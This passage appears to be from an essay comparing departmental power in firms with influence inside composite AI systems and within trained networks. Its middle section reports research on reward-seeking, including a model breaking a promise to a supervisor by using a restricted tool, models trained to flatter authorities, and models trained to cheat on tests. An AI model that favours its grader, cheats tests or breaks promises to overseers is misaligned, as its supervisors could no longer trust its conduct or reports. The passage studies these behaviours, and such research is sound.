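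Lee and colleagues apply their model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out the opposite character. If trainers give a benevolent component more weight but keep the network's overall behaviour close to what it was, either similar components must lose weight or an opposing one must gain it. Lee and colleagues caution that these components need not match any circuit or persona that researchers could find in a real network.

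### Predictions from firms

Research on firms suggests several predictions about composite AI systems. They are inferences by analogy, and none is an established result about AI.

| In firms | Inference for AI systems |
|---|---|
| Departments gain power by coping with uncertainty that affects others | A part whose output the others need but can't check, such as an agent that interprets a vague request, should have a large influence |
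| Departments are stronger when they are hard to replace | An agent with the only access to a database should matter more than one of five identical coders |
| Departments are stronger when much of the work depends on them | An agent that passes on all the messages should have more influence than those at the edge |
| Whoever sets the agenda can often get their favourite plan | A part that draws up the options should shape the result even if other parts vote on them |

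A part of a composite AI system can strongly affect what the system produces without having goals of its own. For example, a tester in a program-writing system may reject half of all drafts just by comparing them with a fixed list. In that case, it serves the goals of whoever wrote the list.

### Groups of language models

In 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues separated the effect of debate among language-model agents from the effect of taking a majority vote. Across seven sets of test questions, voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that researchers had credited to debate. The number of agents that start with an answer may therefore matter more than how well any of them argues for it.

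Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield found in 2025 that models in a discussion often gave up correct answers after reading other models' reasoning. Accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. This counts against a simple version of the uncertainty prediction, in which influence goes to whoever can solve the problem. A possible explanation within Thompson's theory is that colleagues may not be able to tell who is coping with the uncertainty. Neither experiment shows whether agents that express more confidence have more influence on the group's answer, as the logarithmic pool would suggest.

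Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested three arrangements of agents by making some of the agents faulty. Performance fell by 5.5 percent when one agent directed two others who also talked to each other. It fell by 10.5 and 23.7 percent in the other two arrangements, a chain and a group of equals. The arrangement clearly affects how far one agent's errors spread. But the test measured how well each arrangement contains a fault, so it only indirectly supports the idea that the agent at the hub dominates.

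The order in which a model reads options can also affect its choice. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only 65 percent of cases. Newer models may be more consistent, but in a system with a judge like this, whoever orders the options has some agenda-setting power over the choice.

A group of agents can also develop a preference that none of its members had. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Both agents in a pair chose a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. The groups settled on shared names, and some consistently favoured one name even though the agents showed no bias when tested alone. This preference came from the interaction, not from a dominant part of the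 group. A small group of agents that stuck to a different name could sometimes convert the rest, and so dominate without any special skill or position.

### Tendencies that gain weight in training

Reinforcement learning can give a tendency more influence within a single network. The network attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another program, and it may reward something slightly different from what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes a model favour what its grader rewards over what its developers want.

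They could not simply watch the model, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave alike whenever the two agree. So they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a feature of computer code, such as a compact way of writing loops, while the users or the developers preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two. They then calculated

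grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite.

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The documents put the grader in conflict with another authority so that a model could not satisfy both. Without that conflict, a copy that had only read a lot about compact loops might use more of them and appear to be following the grader.

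Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap grew between the early and late stages. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed comparatively flat. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, not to authorities in general.

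The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
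|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to flatter a known authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each model favoured. They also measured two models that another group had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and by much less in the other, which seemed to have learned the cheating less thoroughly.

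These results are good evidence of a tendency, because the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader and observed what it did. They don't show that the tendency is a separate part of the network. Not every model trained this way develops it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models' reinforcement learning may have differed in amount or variety.

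Theoretical work gives a reason why variety could matter. Suppose a network trains for 1,000 steps and a tendency doubles in strength after every 100 steps in which it earns reward. A habit suited to one kind of task starts out 100 times as strong as a general tendency to work out what the grader wants. (The numbers are invented.)

| Training | Growth of each narrow habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Which is stronger at the end |
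|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | 1,024 times | 1,024 times | The habit, by 100 to 1 |
| Ten kinds of task, 100 steps each | 2 times | 1,024 times | Reward-seeking, by about 5 to 1 |

Each habit earns reward only on its own kind of task, whereas reward-seeking earns it on all of them. In a more careful toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common before they can address the root cause.

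Starting conditions matter as well as variety. In a toy model from Geodesic, a tendency that is already strong appears more often, so training has more chances to reinforce it. Geodesic calls this rich-get-richer dynamics. Lachman similarly found that a department's earlier power best predicted its later power, although departments hold on to power in a different way.

The prediction about uncertainty fits reward-seeking fairly well. When tasks vary, the main thing the network can't know in advance is what will earn a high score, and reward-seeking is a way of coping with that. The comparison with outside control is also useful. A grader can shape a system's conduct without being part of it, much as an owner can shape a firm's by judging managers on one measurable target. Both comparisons came after the results were known, so they don't test the theory.

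### Where the comparison with firms fails

The operator of an AI system can easily copy one of its parts, which a firm can't do with an executive. Copying a part changes the pooled result if each copy gets a full share of the weight, but not if the copies split the original's weight. With three copies of part A and one of part B, all equally weighted, the logarithmic pool rises from 0.71 to 0.82. Because parts can be copied, they also lack much of the power that executives get from being hard to replace. An agent may still be the only one with access to a database, but the operator can quickly give another agent the same access.

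A developer can also rewrite an agent's instructions between tasks or change the score on which a module trains. By contrast, if the appliance maker's production chief keeps arguing for a new plant, the other executives have to persuade the chief, offer something in return or find a replacement. Clegg's objection to the theory of departmental power therefore applies with more force to AI systems, because the people who set the rules can also change what the parts are trying to do.

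AI agents usually don't retire, earn bonuses or hope for the top job, so a promise of promotion gives them no reason to support a colleague's plan. Many start each task with no memory of the last one, so they can't build up allies or favours over the years as executives do. Agents with lasting memories might come closer to doing this, but the operator can still erase those memories.

The largest difference between a department in a firm and a tendency in a network is how each gains influence. A department gains power because other people in the firm depend on it, and they can withdraw their support when they no longer do. A tendency gains influence because behaviour that expressed it scored well in training, whether or not anything else in the network relied on it. Promotion is a little like training, since a board may keep choosing executives who hit their targets. But a board can see whom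 it is promoting, while developers who reward good answers may not know which tendency produced them.
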